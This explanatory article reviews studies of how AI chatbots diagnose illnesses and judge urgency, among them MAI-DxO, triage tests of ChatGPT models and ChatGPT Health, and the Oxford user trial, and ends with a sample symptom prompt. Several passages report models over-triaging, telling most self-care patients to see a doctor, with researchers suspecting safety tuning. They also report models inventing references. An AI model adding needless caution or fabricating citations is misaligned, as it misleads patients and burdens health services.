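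The mechanism also explains the invented references rather well. Every citation has the same format, with surnames, a title, a journal and a year, so a model can easily produce a convincing one even if the article doesn't exist. The consistently confident tone has a similar origin, because a model can write fluently about a subject it has learned very little about.

Girish Nadkarni, who heads AI at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, argues more specifically that chatbots mostly match patterns, which works badly when information is scarce. The JAMA Network Open study supports this, because the 21 models that failed so often on the opening details of a case did well with the fuller information available later in the case. The researchers wrote that doctors keep several possibilities open and narrow them down, while language models "collapse prematurely into single answers". Stiftung Warentest's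 typical cases probably resembled the later stage more than the first.

Still, the argument leaves open how often chatbots are wrong. Doctors also depend on probabilities, though the word makes the method sound like guesswork. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 patients with chest pain have angina, and 8 of those 10 feel the pain on the stairs, as do 18 of the other 90. A patient who reports pain on the stairs then has an 8 in 26 chance of having angina, or 31 percent, up from 10 percent. Good diagnosticians routinely make this kind of adjustment, usually without calculating it.

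A defender of the argument can point out that a doctor estimates the probability of an illness, while a chatbot estimates only the probability of a word. But the two are connected. A text might describe a 62-year-old smoker who feels pressure behind the breastbone on exertion, and end with "the most likely diagnosis is". To predict the next word well across thousands of such texts, a model has to learn which illnesses go with which patients. OpenAI also works with more than 250 practising physicians on its model's health answers, and Meta says that over 1,000 physicians helped it select training data.

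The phrase "no medical understanding" is harder to interpret. If understanding affects the answers, testers can look for it, for instance by changing one fact in a case (the chest pain now comes at rest) and checking whether the advice changes as it should. A patient has no need to worry about a lack of understanding that affects no answer. The foundation's own ranking is also a problem for the argument, because the method all the chatbots share can't explain why the best one did better than the weakest.

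The foundation's better argument, which Kurier mentions briefly, is that no chatbot can examine the patient. An excellent doctor who had only the typed message would have the same limitation.

### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

Microsoft has built an accurate diagnostic system out of language models, so predicting text does not make accurate diagnosis impossible. *Science* published the company's study on 22 October 2026, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

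The system, MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), runs several copies of a language model at once and gives them different roles, somewhat like a panel of doctors. One copy may defend a diagnosis while another looks for reasons to reject it. The system starts with only part of the case and decides step by step which questions to ask and which examinations to order, taking the likely cost of each examination into account. It revises its list of possible illnesses after each result. This procedure guards against settling on one answer too soon, a habit the JAMA Network Open team criticised.

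*Microsofts Diagnose-KI schlägt Ärzte in Tests* (Ben, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 especially difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians working without aids diagnosed 22 percent correctly, and those who could consult reference works and search the internet 36 percent. In a second test, with more everyday cases from American emergency departments, the system reached 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

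Allowing physicians to use reference works answers an earlier objection. Microsoft's first result, announced in 2025, was 85.5 percent for its system and 20 percent for 21 physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised the conditions as artificial because the physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues. They also thought 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. Access to textbooks and the internet did help the physicians, but it closed less than a quarter of the gap.

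In 2026, each physician still worked without colleagues, and all were generalists, whereas in a hospital such cases usually go to specialists or teams. A family doctor who doesn't recognize a disease seen once in a career but refers the patient has done nothing wrong. The second test is fairer in this respect, and its gap is 33 percentage points rather than 47. The gap would presumably be smaller still for illnesses as common as a bladder infection, where physicians make few mistakes. Both tests were also simulations based on existing case files. The system received each result it requested in clear medical language, from a patient who never forgot, misunderstood or exaggerated anything.

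MAI-DxO is not a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone, so its score does not directly measure the performance of the free version of ChatGPT. But Microsoft tried the system with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, the same five companies whose chatbots Stiftung Warentest tested. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the panel procedure added a further gain. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

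Another study in Science, from April 2026, used records of real patients. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave a language model and two physicians the notes from three stages of care for 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel, a Boston hospital. Notes from the first stage typically contain little more than vital signs, age, sex and a short description. The model was exactly or nearly right 67 percent of the time and the physicians 50 and 55 percent, according to Smithsonian Magazine. With 76 patients, the margin of error on the model's score is about 11 points either way, so some of its lead over the better physician may be luck. But it clearly did no worse than the physicians on notes that hospital staff had written during ordinary shifts.

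However, staff had written them, not the patients. One commentator quoted by Medical Brief warned that the study gives the public no reason to replace medical advice with freely available AI tools. Microsoft now plans to test MAI-DxO under real conditions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where researchers will compare its assessments with those of the treating doctors.

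## Checking whether urgency is judged correctly

Someone who types symptoms into a chatbot late in the evening has to decide whether to go to hospital, ring the doctor's practice in the morning or go to bed. A diagnosis is useful mainly because it helps with that decision. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) therefore treats advice on where to seek care as more relevant to lay people than a diagnosis.

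*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health with the case of a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes whose blood values showed ketoacidosis. In this condition, a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat instead of sugar, which makes the blood acidic and can be fatal without hospital treatment. Some answers recognised "early" or "mild" ketoacidosis but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which is under-triage despite a correct diagnosis. Another case was a 24-year-old who had had a sore throat for three days, with a temperature of 37.5 degrees and no trouble eating or drinking. The study's physicians thought this patient could stay at home, but 13 of 16 answers recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which is over-triage.

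Under-triage and over-triage need separate counts because a program can avoid one completely by always committing the other. If it sends everybody to the emergency department, for example, it never under-triages. Under-triage can kill a patient, while over-triage does a little harm to many people. Kopka and colleagues mention that, besides burdening doctors and emergency departments, over-triage can add to the worry of people who are already anxious about their health. Users may also come to believe that every minor symptom needs a doctor.

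Stiftung Warentest's five cases could not show how often either error occurs. Researchers tried to measure this in two larger studies from February 2026, but their results seem to contradict each other.

### Twenty-two ChatGPT models and 45 real cases

Kopka and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin gave 45 cases to 22 of the models behind ChatGPT, running each case ten times on each model and producing 9,900 answers. They began in January 2025 and added new models as OpenAI released them, ending with GPT-5.2 in January 2026. The cases came from people who had described their symptoms in an online community to find out whether and where to get care. According to HealthCapital, the cases included a tendon or ligament strained the day before and a single day of mild diarrhoea.

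Two physicians decided how urgent each case was. They classed 2 cases as emergencies, 30 as needing a doctor but not immediately, and 13 as suitable for self-care. The team chose this mix to match the complaints that people take to the internet, few of which are emergencies. Each model had to pick one of the same three levels.

The most accurate model, o1-mini, chose the right level of urgency in 74 percent of its answers, and the least accurate, GPT-4.1 nano, in 44 percent. Even 74 percent is not impressive, because a program that replied "see a doctor in the next week" to every message would have been right in 30 of the 45 cases, or 67 percent, while missing both emergencies.

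Every model except GPT-5 judged both emergencies correctly in every run. GPT-5 was wrong in 2 of 20 runs without its reasoning mode (in which a model works through a problem before answering) and in 3 of 20 with it. On the cases between emergencies and self-care, o1-mini was right 97 percent of the time. The models did much worse on the 13 self-care cases, the mildest in the study. Of the 2,860 answers that the 22 models gave to these cases, 2,573 (90 percent) were wrong, making up 70 percent of all errors in the study. None of the 13 cases was judged correctly by every model in every run, and three were never judged correctly by any model.

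HealthCapital reports that only a few models, such as o4, o3 and GPT-5, advised self-care at all. But in the paper's detailed results, nine of the 22 models never recognised a self-care case, five did so in at most 5 percent of their answers, and the other eight did so in 13 to 49 percent. The table shows five of the 22 models, oldest first. Its last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how well a model's ten runs agreed with one another. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

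| Model | Patients needing care whom it sent to a doctor or hospital | Self-care patients whom it told to stay at home | Agreement between runs (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 0% | 0.96 |
| o4-mini-high | 86% | 49% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 98% | 26% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 100% | 1% | 0.85 |

GPT-4.1 sometimes advised self-care, but only to patients who needed a doctor. o4-mini-high had the best record on self-care, but it told about one in seven patients who needed care to stay at home. GPT-5 with reasoning balanced the two kinds of error better, but GPT-5.2 again sent almost everyone to a doctor.

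According to HealthCapital, Kopka concluded that a newer model does not necessarily advise patients better, and that good results in medical examinations do not prove that it does. The table supports this. Releases differed largely in how often the model recommended staying at home, and OpenAI may have changed that for reasons other than accuracy. The researchers suspect that safety measures make models less likely to advise self-care and that reasoning sometimes overcomes this effect, but they could not test this from outside the company. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 too, so the study cannot show how the current models behave.

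The study also confirms that a single answer can mislead. GPT-5 gave both right and wrong answers to the same question in 42 percent of cases, and o4-mini-high did so in 44 percent, compared with 11 percent for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. But high consistency isn't necessarily a good sign, because GPT-4.1 was so consistent partly as a result of giving nearly everyone the same advice.

Most errors were overly cautious, so the team tried taking the least urgent of each model's ten answers. This raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in self-care cases. Taking the most common answer did not help. The researchers warn patients against choosing the least urgent answer themselves, because it could be wrong in an emergency such as a heart attack.

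Two emergencies are too few to show that the models are safe. The finding about mild cases is much firmer, and it concerns the decision people most need help with. According to Kopka and colleagues, lay people usually recognise an emergency themselves but struggle to tell when they can stay at home. An earlier review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found that lay people were 47 to 62 percent accurate and language models 58 to 76 percent. So the models have an advantage overall, but most of them offer little help in deciding when to stay at home.

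### The emergencies ChatGPT Health missed

Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York began testing ChatGPT Health on 9 January 2026, two days after OpenAI launched it. They published the results in Nature Medicine in February. Clinicians had written 30 scenarios from 21 medical fields, each in two versions, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood values.

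The researchers then gave the chatbot every vignette under 16 conditions, which covered all combinations of four details: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion (such as "it's nothing serious"), and whether something such as insurance or transport made it hard to get care. In each of its 960 answers, the chatbot chose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

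The physicians accepted only one level as correct for half of the vignettes. ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale, with 93 percent right for patients who could wait weeks and 77 percent for those who needed a doctor within two days. It did badly at both ends. It rated the urgency too high in 83 of 128 answers about patients who could stay at home (65 percent), mostly by one level, and sent none of them to an emergency department. It rated the urgency too low in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52 percent).

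Those 64 answers concern only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each presented in two versions under 16 conditions. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 28 of the 33 misses were for asthma and five were for ketoacidosis, all in the version with blood values. ChatGPT Health therefore told the diabetic patient to go to hospital in 27 of 32 answers. Healthcare Brew (2026) wrote that the chatbot did not tell patients with either illness to go to hospital, which is misleading about ketoacidosis.

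The 36-year-old asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an emergency inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient could blow out air at only about 60 percent of their personal best, and carbon dioxide had begun to build up in the blood, a sign that the lungs were tiring. ChatGPT Health mentioned the carbon dioxide but explained it away. Several answers cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

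By contrast, ChatGPT Health made no mistakes in 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the main artery. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing. Including these 128 answers lowers the rate of missed emergencies from 52 to 17 percent.

Most of the 16 conditions made little difference. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, although the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one. An opinion from a friend or relative mattered only in borderline cases, where it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3 to 13 percent. Nearly all the changed recommendations stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

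Blood values and other measurements had a larger effect, cutting over-triage of patients who could stay at home from 95 to 34 percent, because a normal result gave the chatbot a reason to reassure them. Most people at home have no such results to type in, so the relevant figure for them is 95 percent, which is close to the 90 percent from Berlin.

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee pointed out that the 960 answers amount to much less than 960 tests if the varied details hardly change the advice. That is right, especially for the emergencies, where the 64 answers cover only two illnesses. Another referee argued that people in a real emergency ring for an ambulance instead of consulting a chatbot. The researchers answered that ChatGPT Health is available around the clock and does not turn urgent cases away. They could have added that people do ring for an ambulance when someone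 collapses with a stroke, but are much more likely to ask a chatbot when they have been wheezing since breakfast and aren't sure whether it is serious, which is the sort of case ChatGPT Health got wrong.

### OpenAI's reply and a repeat of the test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a verdict on a single message. OpenAI also told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that it continuously updates the model.

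The objection has some substance, because the researchers' prompt required one letter from A to D and told the chatbot to choose even if it would normally ask questions first. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already argued that their descriptions were clear and complete, and that the chatbot was unlikely to do better with the patchy ones real users provide.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much the format mattered. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and so on. They used the original prompt and three alternatives. One reworded the case as a patient might, another allowed a free answer instead of a letter, and the third did both. Two language models then assigned each free answer an urgency level. The last column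 of the table covers only the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, with two versions of each.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers within the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's | Free | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84% | 21% |

This is only partly favourable to OpenAI. The measured rate of missed emergencies was higher with free answers, which are closer to ordinary use. However, all the misses in the patient's wording were third-level recommendations, and the answers typically told the patient to get medical attention the same day. The scale has no level for "today", so this advice counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". For the diabetic patient without blood values, the answers added that he should go straight to the emergency department if his sugar was high or he couldn't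 measure it. Three in five free answers made the urgency depend on something the patient would have to check or report, but the test ended before anyone could do so.

In a smaller experiment with a different description of asthma, the answer format had the opposite effect. Three of the models recommended emergency care in at most 24 percent of runs when they had to pick a letter, and in all runs when they could answer freely. The format clearly affects the result, but the direction varies, so the effect can't be corrected for.

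Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, so they have not refuted the finding about it. But they have shown that nobody should quote 52 percent as the share of emergencies it misses. The asthma case, which accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, is harder to dismiss. When the description included only symptoms, the six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, in 1 of 6 when they could answer the original wording freely, and in none of 12 when they could answer the patient's wording freely. Doctors disagree about this case, however. The physician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro's team doubted that the emergency department was the only correct choice, while Ramaswamy and colleagues maintain that no experienced clinician would delay.

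### Why ChatGPT looks too cautious in one study and not cautious enough in the other

Both studies found that ChatGPT tells most people who could stay at home to see a doctor. Their results for emergencies differ, and much of the difference comes from the choice of cases.

A program cannot over-triage a patient who needs the highest level of care or under-triage one who needs the lowest, so the mix of cases affects which errors it makes. A chatbot that always recommended seeing a doctor soon would over-triage 13 of the 45 Berlin cases and under-triage two, which would make it look far too cautious. If every case were an emergency, the same chatbot would under-triage them all. Real chatbots are less crude, but many also lean towards the middle.

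Two older results show the effect with nearly the same model. In the Berlin study, GPT-3.5 Turbo never advised less urgent care than a case needed. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* (Fraser et al., 2023) had tested ChatGPT with version 3.5 on the details of 37 emergency department patients. ChatGPT was never too cautious with these patients, and its advice was unsafe for 15 of them (41 percent).

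The type of emergency matters too. If the Mount Sinai team had used only strokes and allergic reactions, ChatGPT Health would have had a perfect score. The Berlin study's two emergencies may have been easy to recognise. The teams also tested different products, since ChatGPT Health ran on a small version of GPT-5 that was not among the 22 models in the Berlin study.

Tests of later models are more encouraging. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers questions about breathing and lung problems, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 5 percent of its answers and over-triaged in another 5 percent. It under-triaged 8 percent of the high-risk cases, compared with 16 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22 percent for Grok 4.1. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89 percent accuracy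 for six chatbots on 50 cases, half of them emergencies. Each case was run three times, and the share of cases on which all three runs agreed ranged from 78 percent for Claude to 96 percent for a chatbot called AQ, with ChatGPT at 94 percent. Both tests suggest that newer chatbots judge urgency better than the Mount Sinai figures imply. But neither used the Berlin cases, so they can't show whether the models have become better at telling people to stay at home.

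### What the errors cost among 1,000 invented users

Error rates are easier to judge as numbers of people. Suppose that 1,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and all do what it recommends. Of these, 40 have an emergency, 670 need a doctor but not immediately, and 290 could look after themselves. These numbers are illustrative and roughly follow the mix of cases in the Berlin study, because nobody knows the true mix among chatbot users.

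At ChatGPT Health's headline rates, 65% over-triage would then mean about 189 needless visits (290 × 0.65), and 52% under-triage would mean about 21 missed emergencies (40 × 0.52).

| Assumed error rates | Needless visits | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of self-care users sent to a doctor, 1% of emergencies missed (close to the Berlin average) | 261 | 0 or 1 |
| 65% and 52% (ChatGPT Health, two illnesses) | 189 | 21 |
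| 65% and 17% (ChatGPT Health, textbook emergencies included) | 189 | 7 |

A chatbot with the rates in the second row saves about 72 visits compared with one in the first row, but misses about 20 more emergencies. Hardly anyone thinks a missed emergency is no worse than three or four unnecessary trips to a doctor, so on these assumptions the over-cautious chatbot is clearly the better choice.

The answer depends heavily on how common emergencies are. If only four of the 1,000 users had an emergency and the other 36 belonged to the middle group, the same 72 visits would have to be weighed against two missed emergencies, or about 36 visits for each. Most people would probably still prefer the cautious chatbot, but a health service short of appointments might have to consider whether the visits are justified.

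The table leaves out a risk to the middle group. At the rates of o4-mini-high, the chatbot in the Berlin study most willing to recommend self-care, needless visits would fall to about 148. But around 100 people who needed an appointment would stay at home, and some of them would get worse.

Many of these visits would have happened without the chatbot. In a randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants judged how urgent cases were before and after using ChatGPT. They recognised 16 percent of self-care cases beforehand and 8 percent afterwards. At those rates, the 290 invented users would make about 243 needless visits without ChatGPT and 267 with it, an increase of 24. Participants also recognised more emergencies with ChatGPT, 91 percent instead of 68, which would cut the number missed from about 13 to 4. The improvement in recognising emergencies was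 not statistically significant, so the nine extra emergencies caught are much less certain than the 24 extra visits.

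## What changes when patients describe their own symptoms

Stiftung Warentest's testers already knew each diagnosis and which details mattered, but patients know neither. Kerstin Denecke, a professor of medical informatics, told the foundation that patients often leave out their age or sex, or mention only the symptoms that fit their fears. A missing age is easy to correct, but selective reporting is harder because people don't notice they are doing it. For example, someone afraid of a heart attack might mention a tight chest but forget that they spent the afternoon moving furniture, which leads the chatbot to focus on heart problems.

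Denecke had discussed this at a press briefing in April 2026, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *Chatbots als Erstkontakt bei medizinischen Fragen* (2026). She pointed out that a family doctor knows the patient's history and can look at the patient, while a chatbot has only what the user types and rarely asks for what is missing. The typical user enters some symptoms and asks for help. Elena Link, a communication researcher at the University of Mainz, added that people sometimes can't put a complaint into words at all and need a doctor who can tell from their gestures and expression how bad the pain is and exactly where it is.

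Neither of them put a number on the loss. A research team at the University of Oxford has.

### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean and his colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Most participants had no medical training. Each received a detailed written scenario with symptoms, medical history and some lifestyle details, and had to respond as though it were happening to them at home. One scenario described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another a new mother who was constantly exhausted and out of breath, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026), an excerpt from the news site 404 Media.

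The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, which mainly meant Google, as The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports. Afterwards, everyone said what condition might explain the symptoms and where they should seek help. A panel of doctors had decided the right course of action in advance.

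The models identified the condition in 94.9 percent of cases when researchers typed in the full scenarios, but in fewer than 34.5 percent when participants did the typing. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that about 45 percent of participants chose the right course of action. The control group did at least as well on both questions. A GP who co-authored the trial goes further in *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, published by the international vaccine alliance Gavi, saying that people with a chatbot were less likely to identify the condition than people without one.

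The 34.5 percent reflects how participants and chatbots performed together, and either could miss the diagnosis, so 404 Media is not quite right to attribute the figure to the models. The GP writes that the chatbots frequently mentioned the right illness during the conversation, but that participants did not always notice it or remember it when they gave their final answer.

### Where the conversations went wrong

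The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found faults by both users and chatbots, according to Nature Asia (2026). The Star reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from the user, who had typed too little or left out the most relevant symptoms. If that share comes from the 30 conversations, it represents about 15 of them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 31 to 69 percent. Omissions by users are clearly a major cause of failure, but the trial doesn't show much more precisely how large a part they play.

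One participant told a chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, without mentioning where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones, and the missing details would probably have pointed to them. The participant had those details in writing. People in the trial had a page of accurate information in front of them, so they did not have to recall symptoms or find words for a strange sensation. They still passed on only part of the information, presumably because nothing on the page marked which lines were important.

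Another pair of conversations started from the same information: a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The first participant called the headache terrible. GPT-4o suggested migraine or tension, and recommended rest in a dark room and ordinary painkillers. The second wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this participant to go to an emergency department because of a possible brain haemorrhage or meningitis.

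"Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said. That is a little unfair to the chatbot, since a doctor would also react to the word "suddenly". Sudden onset helps distinguish a bleed in the brain from a migraine. The chatbot's mistake was in its first answer. A stiff neck and sensitivity to light were already enough to make meningitis worth mentioning, and a single question about how the headache began would have revealed that it came on suddenly.

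Some errors came from the models alone. The models focused on irrelevant details, gave one person part of an American phone number, and suggested that another call the Australian emergency number.

A rough calculation suggests that if every user described the case perfectly, the joint score would rise from 34.5 percent to about 57 percent, still far below the 94.9 percent the models managed alone. The calculation assumes that the diagnosis can get lost at two points, when the user describes the case and when the user picks an answer out of the reply, and that both lose the same share. The joint score is 36 percent of the models' own score (0.345 / 0.949), so each step keeps about 60 percent of the cases (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). Removing only the first loss gives 0.949 × 0.6, or about 57 percent. Nobody knows whether the two losses are equal, but advice on prompting that deals only with what users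 type in does not reduce the second.

Even when the researchers entered the whole scenario, the models struggled to distinguish urgent from non-urgent cases. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, suspects that models learn a good deal about illnesses from textbooks and case reports, but little about the less clear-cut decisions that doctors learn to make through experience.

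### How far the trial applies to today's chatbots

Participants used the chatbots about a year before publication. GPT-4o was a leading model when OpenAI released it in 2024, but the company has since phased it out, and several generations have followed. Citing internal data, an OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that current models answer health questions significantly better and make far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations.

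This weakens some of the trial's findings more than others. A newer model would be less likely to give out half a phone number, and it might well recognise the meningitis. But the trial's models already identified the condition in 95 percent of cases when given the full text, so their medical knowledge was not what held the participants back, at least on the diagnosis. A model with more knowledge still can't use a symptom that nobody typed, or make a reader notice the third item in a list. The GP who wrote for Gavi says that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The large test of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues published in the same month used a much newer product, but with written cases instead of users, so it can't show whether people now get more out of a conversation.

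Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, raises a different objection. The participants asked about invented scenarios, and people may behave differently when the illness is their own. It is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. A person who has gallstones can say where it hurts without looking anything up, and has good reason to read the reply carefully. But a real patient has no written summary to copy from, and may be frightened or feverish.

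### People write less to a machine

Reluctance may explain part of the gap. In a 2026 study in Nature Health, Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues asked 500 people to write reports of two common complaints, unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms. They led participants to believe that either an AI chatbot or a human doctor would read the reports, then compared how suitable the reports were for judging urgency.

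People wrote worse symptom reports when they expected a chatbot, rather than a doctor, to read them. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) gives an average length of 228.7 characters for reports to the chatbot and 255.6 for reports to the doctor, a difference of 10.5 percent. The quality of the reports fell by 8 percent, according to *SherlockMS and the Case of the Half-Truth*, a humorous column from a hospital centre in Dresden that retells the study as a detective story. Neither account gives the spread of the scores, so it is unclear whether most people wrote slightly less or a few people wrote much less.

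These effects are small. Twenty-seven characters is about the length of "worse when I climb stairs". The researchers argue that the loss still matters in practice, and it can, because that phrase might distinguish angina from a pulled muscle. Usually, though, the missing words will matter less. A loss of 8 percent is also far too small to explain why the Oxford participants did so badly. People would probably have left most of the same details out of a letter to a doctor, but the doctor would then have asked about them.

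One clear strength of the study is that the effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time, which partly answers objections like Goh's. Kunde and Reis suggest that people expect a machine to match standard patterns and miss what is individual about them, which psychologists call uniqueness neglect. They suggest that doubts about the machine's diagnostic ability and worries about privacy add to this. The university presents these as likely reasons, not as results.

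### What the 80 percent failure rate measures

The study of 21 language models in JAMA Network Open supports a milder conclusion than the news reports did. At first it seems to show the same weakness, with models failing four times out of five when they are given too little information.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on 29 published teaching cases in stages. The model first gave a differential diagnosis, a list of illnesses that could explain the findings so far. It then answered questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, keeping everything from the earlier stages. The researchers ran each case three times and collected 16,254 answers. The models ranged from older ones such as GPT-4o, which the Oxford team also used, to much newer ones such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

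On the differential diagnosis, failure rates often exceeded 80 percent. These were select-all-that-apply questions, and an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no wrong one. Under this strict standard, a model that classifies each of ten options correctly 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right in about 20 percent of its attempts (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80 percent. The models' overall accuracy was between 81 and 90 percent.

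The paper's summary score also makes the models look less accurate than they were. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in five categories on the five axes of a radar chart, then divide the area of the resulting shape by the largest possible area. Because area grows with the square of the sides, a model that is 80 percent accurate on every axis scores only 0.64. Grok 4, among the best, scored 0.78, which is equivalent to about 88 percent accuracy on every axis.

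It is also hard to say how much of the failure came from missing information. At the early stage, the models knew less about the patient, but they also faced a different, harder question, because they had to list every plausible illness instead of naming one. Separating the two effects would require asking the same question after removing facts from the case. Ramaswamy's team did something close to this by presenting each scenario with and without measurements such as blood values. Including the measurements sharply reduced needless referrals.

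Two more things limit what the study can show about patients. The researchers switched off web search and the optional reasoning settings, both of which a user may well have on. No doctors took part either, so the paper's remark that doctors keep considering several possibilities while models settle on one answer too early is an interpretation. Rao and colleagues state that they did not design the study to compare models with people.

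Mass General Brigham reports that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time once they had all the relevant information, but that they were weakest at differential diagnosis. The first reply to a short message is therefore the least trustworthy part of a conversation, even though it usually sounds as confident as the rest.

### The recommended prompt, filled in

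Stiftung Warentest offers a template to address these problems. Users fill in blanks about themselves and their symptoms, and the rest of the text specifies what kind of reply the chatbot should give. Dieckmann prints the template in full. The following invented example serves the same purpose, with some additions, for a man with back pain that runs into his leg.

> I am a 46-year-old man with high blood pressure, for which I take ramipril, and no other illnesses. For nine days I have had pain on the left side of my lower back. It runs through the buttock and down the back of the leg to the outside of the foot, and my little toe tingles. It started the morning after I carried boxes up two flights of stairs. I did not fall. On a scale of 0 to 10 it is usually a 5, and a 7 when I sit for long, bend forward or cough. Lying on my side with my knees bent helps. I can stand on tiptoe on either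 leg. I have no fever, no numbness around the genitals or anus, and no trouble with my bladder or bowels. Reply as an experienced GP would. If you need to know anything else, ask me before you answer. Then number the possible causes, starting with the most likely, and tell me which of my details fit each one and which don't. For each cause, say how soon I should have it checked, by what kind of doctor, and what I should do next. Finish with one overall recommendation, and tell me which changes would mean going to hospital immediately. Keep to established facts. Use everyday words and explain any medical term you can't avoid.

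The additions are the medicine, the severity, how the pain began, the symptoms he does *not* have, the invitation to ask questions and the single recommendation at the end. Comparing the template with the studies makes the reasons for them clear.

### Which parts have evidence behind them

The template starts with the patient's sex, age and earlier illnesses, which include two of the details that Denecke finds missing. None of the studies above measured how much each detail improves an answer, but there are clear medical reasons to include them. The right advice for a bladder infection, for instance, depends on the patient's sex. Surprisingly, the template has no blank for medicines or pregnancy, which also matter for illnesses in the foundation's own test. Link pointed out that the more precisely people describe themselves, the better the answer can fit them, but the more easily somebody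 could trace the data back to them.

The symptoms part of the template, which covers place, duration and triggers, has the best support. The gallstone conversation failed because it lacked the place and frequency of the pain, and Kurier reports the foundation's warning that one missing detail can make the answer wrong. Yet someone who filled in the template completely could still repeat the mistake of the headache conversation. The template offers only days, weeks or months for the duration, and has no place for how suddenly a symptom began or how severe it is. Differences in those details are why one participant was sent to hospital and the other to a dark room.

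The symptoms that a patient does not have are just as informative. In the example, normal bladder function and normal feeling around the genitals make a crushed nerve bundle at the base of the spine less likely. But most people with a sore back don't know that these details matter, so they are unlikely to mention them. A list of blanks to fill in can't solve this completely, because the absent symptoms that matter differ from illness to illness.

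Telling the chatbot to reply as an experienced GP is standard prompting advice. Link repeated it at the briefing but said she was not the person to say exactly what a perfect prompt looks like. When a journalist asked whether a chatbot answers better as a male doctor than as a female one, Denecke said she would have to try it. The instruction may well affect the tone and wording, but neither the Oxford nor the Würzburg team tested whether it makes diagnoses more accurate.

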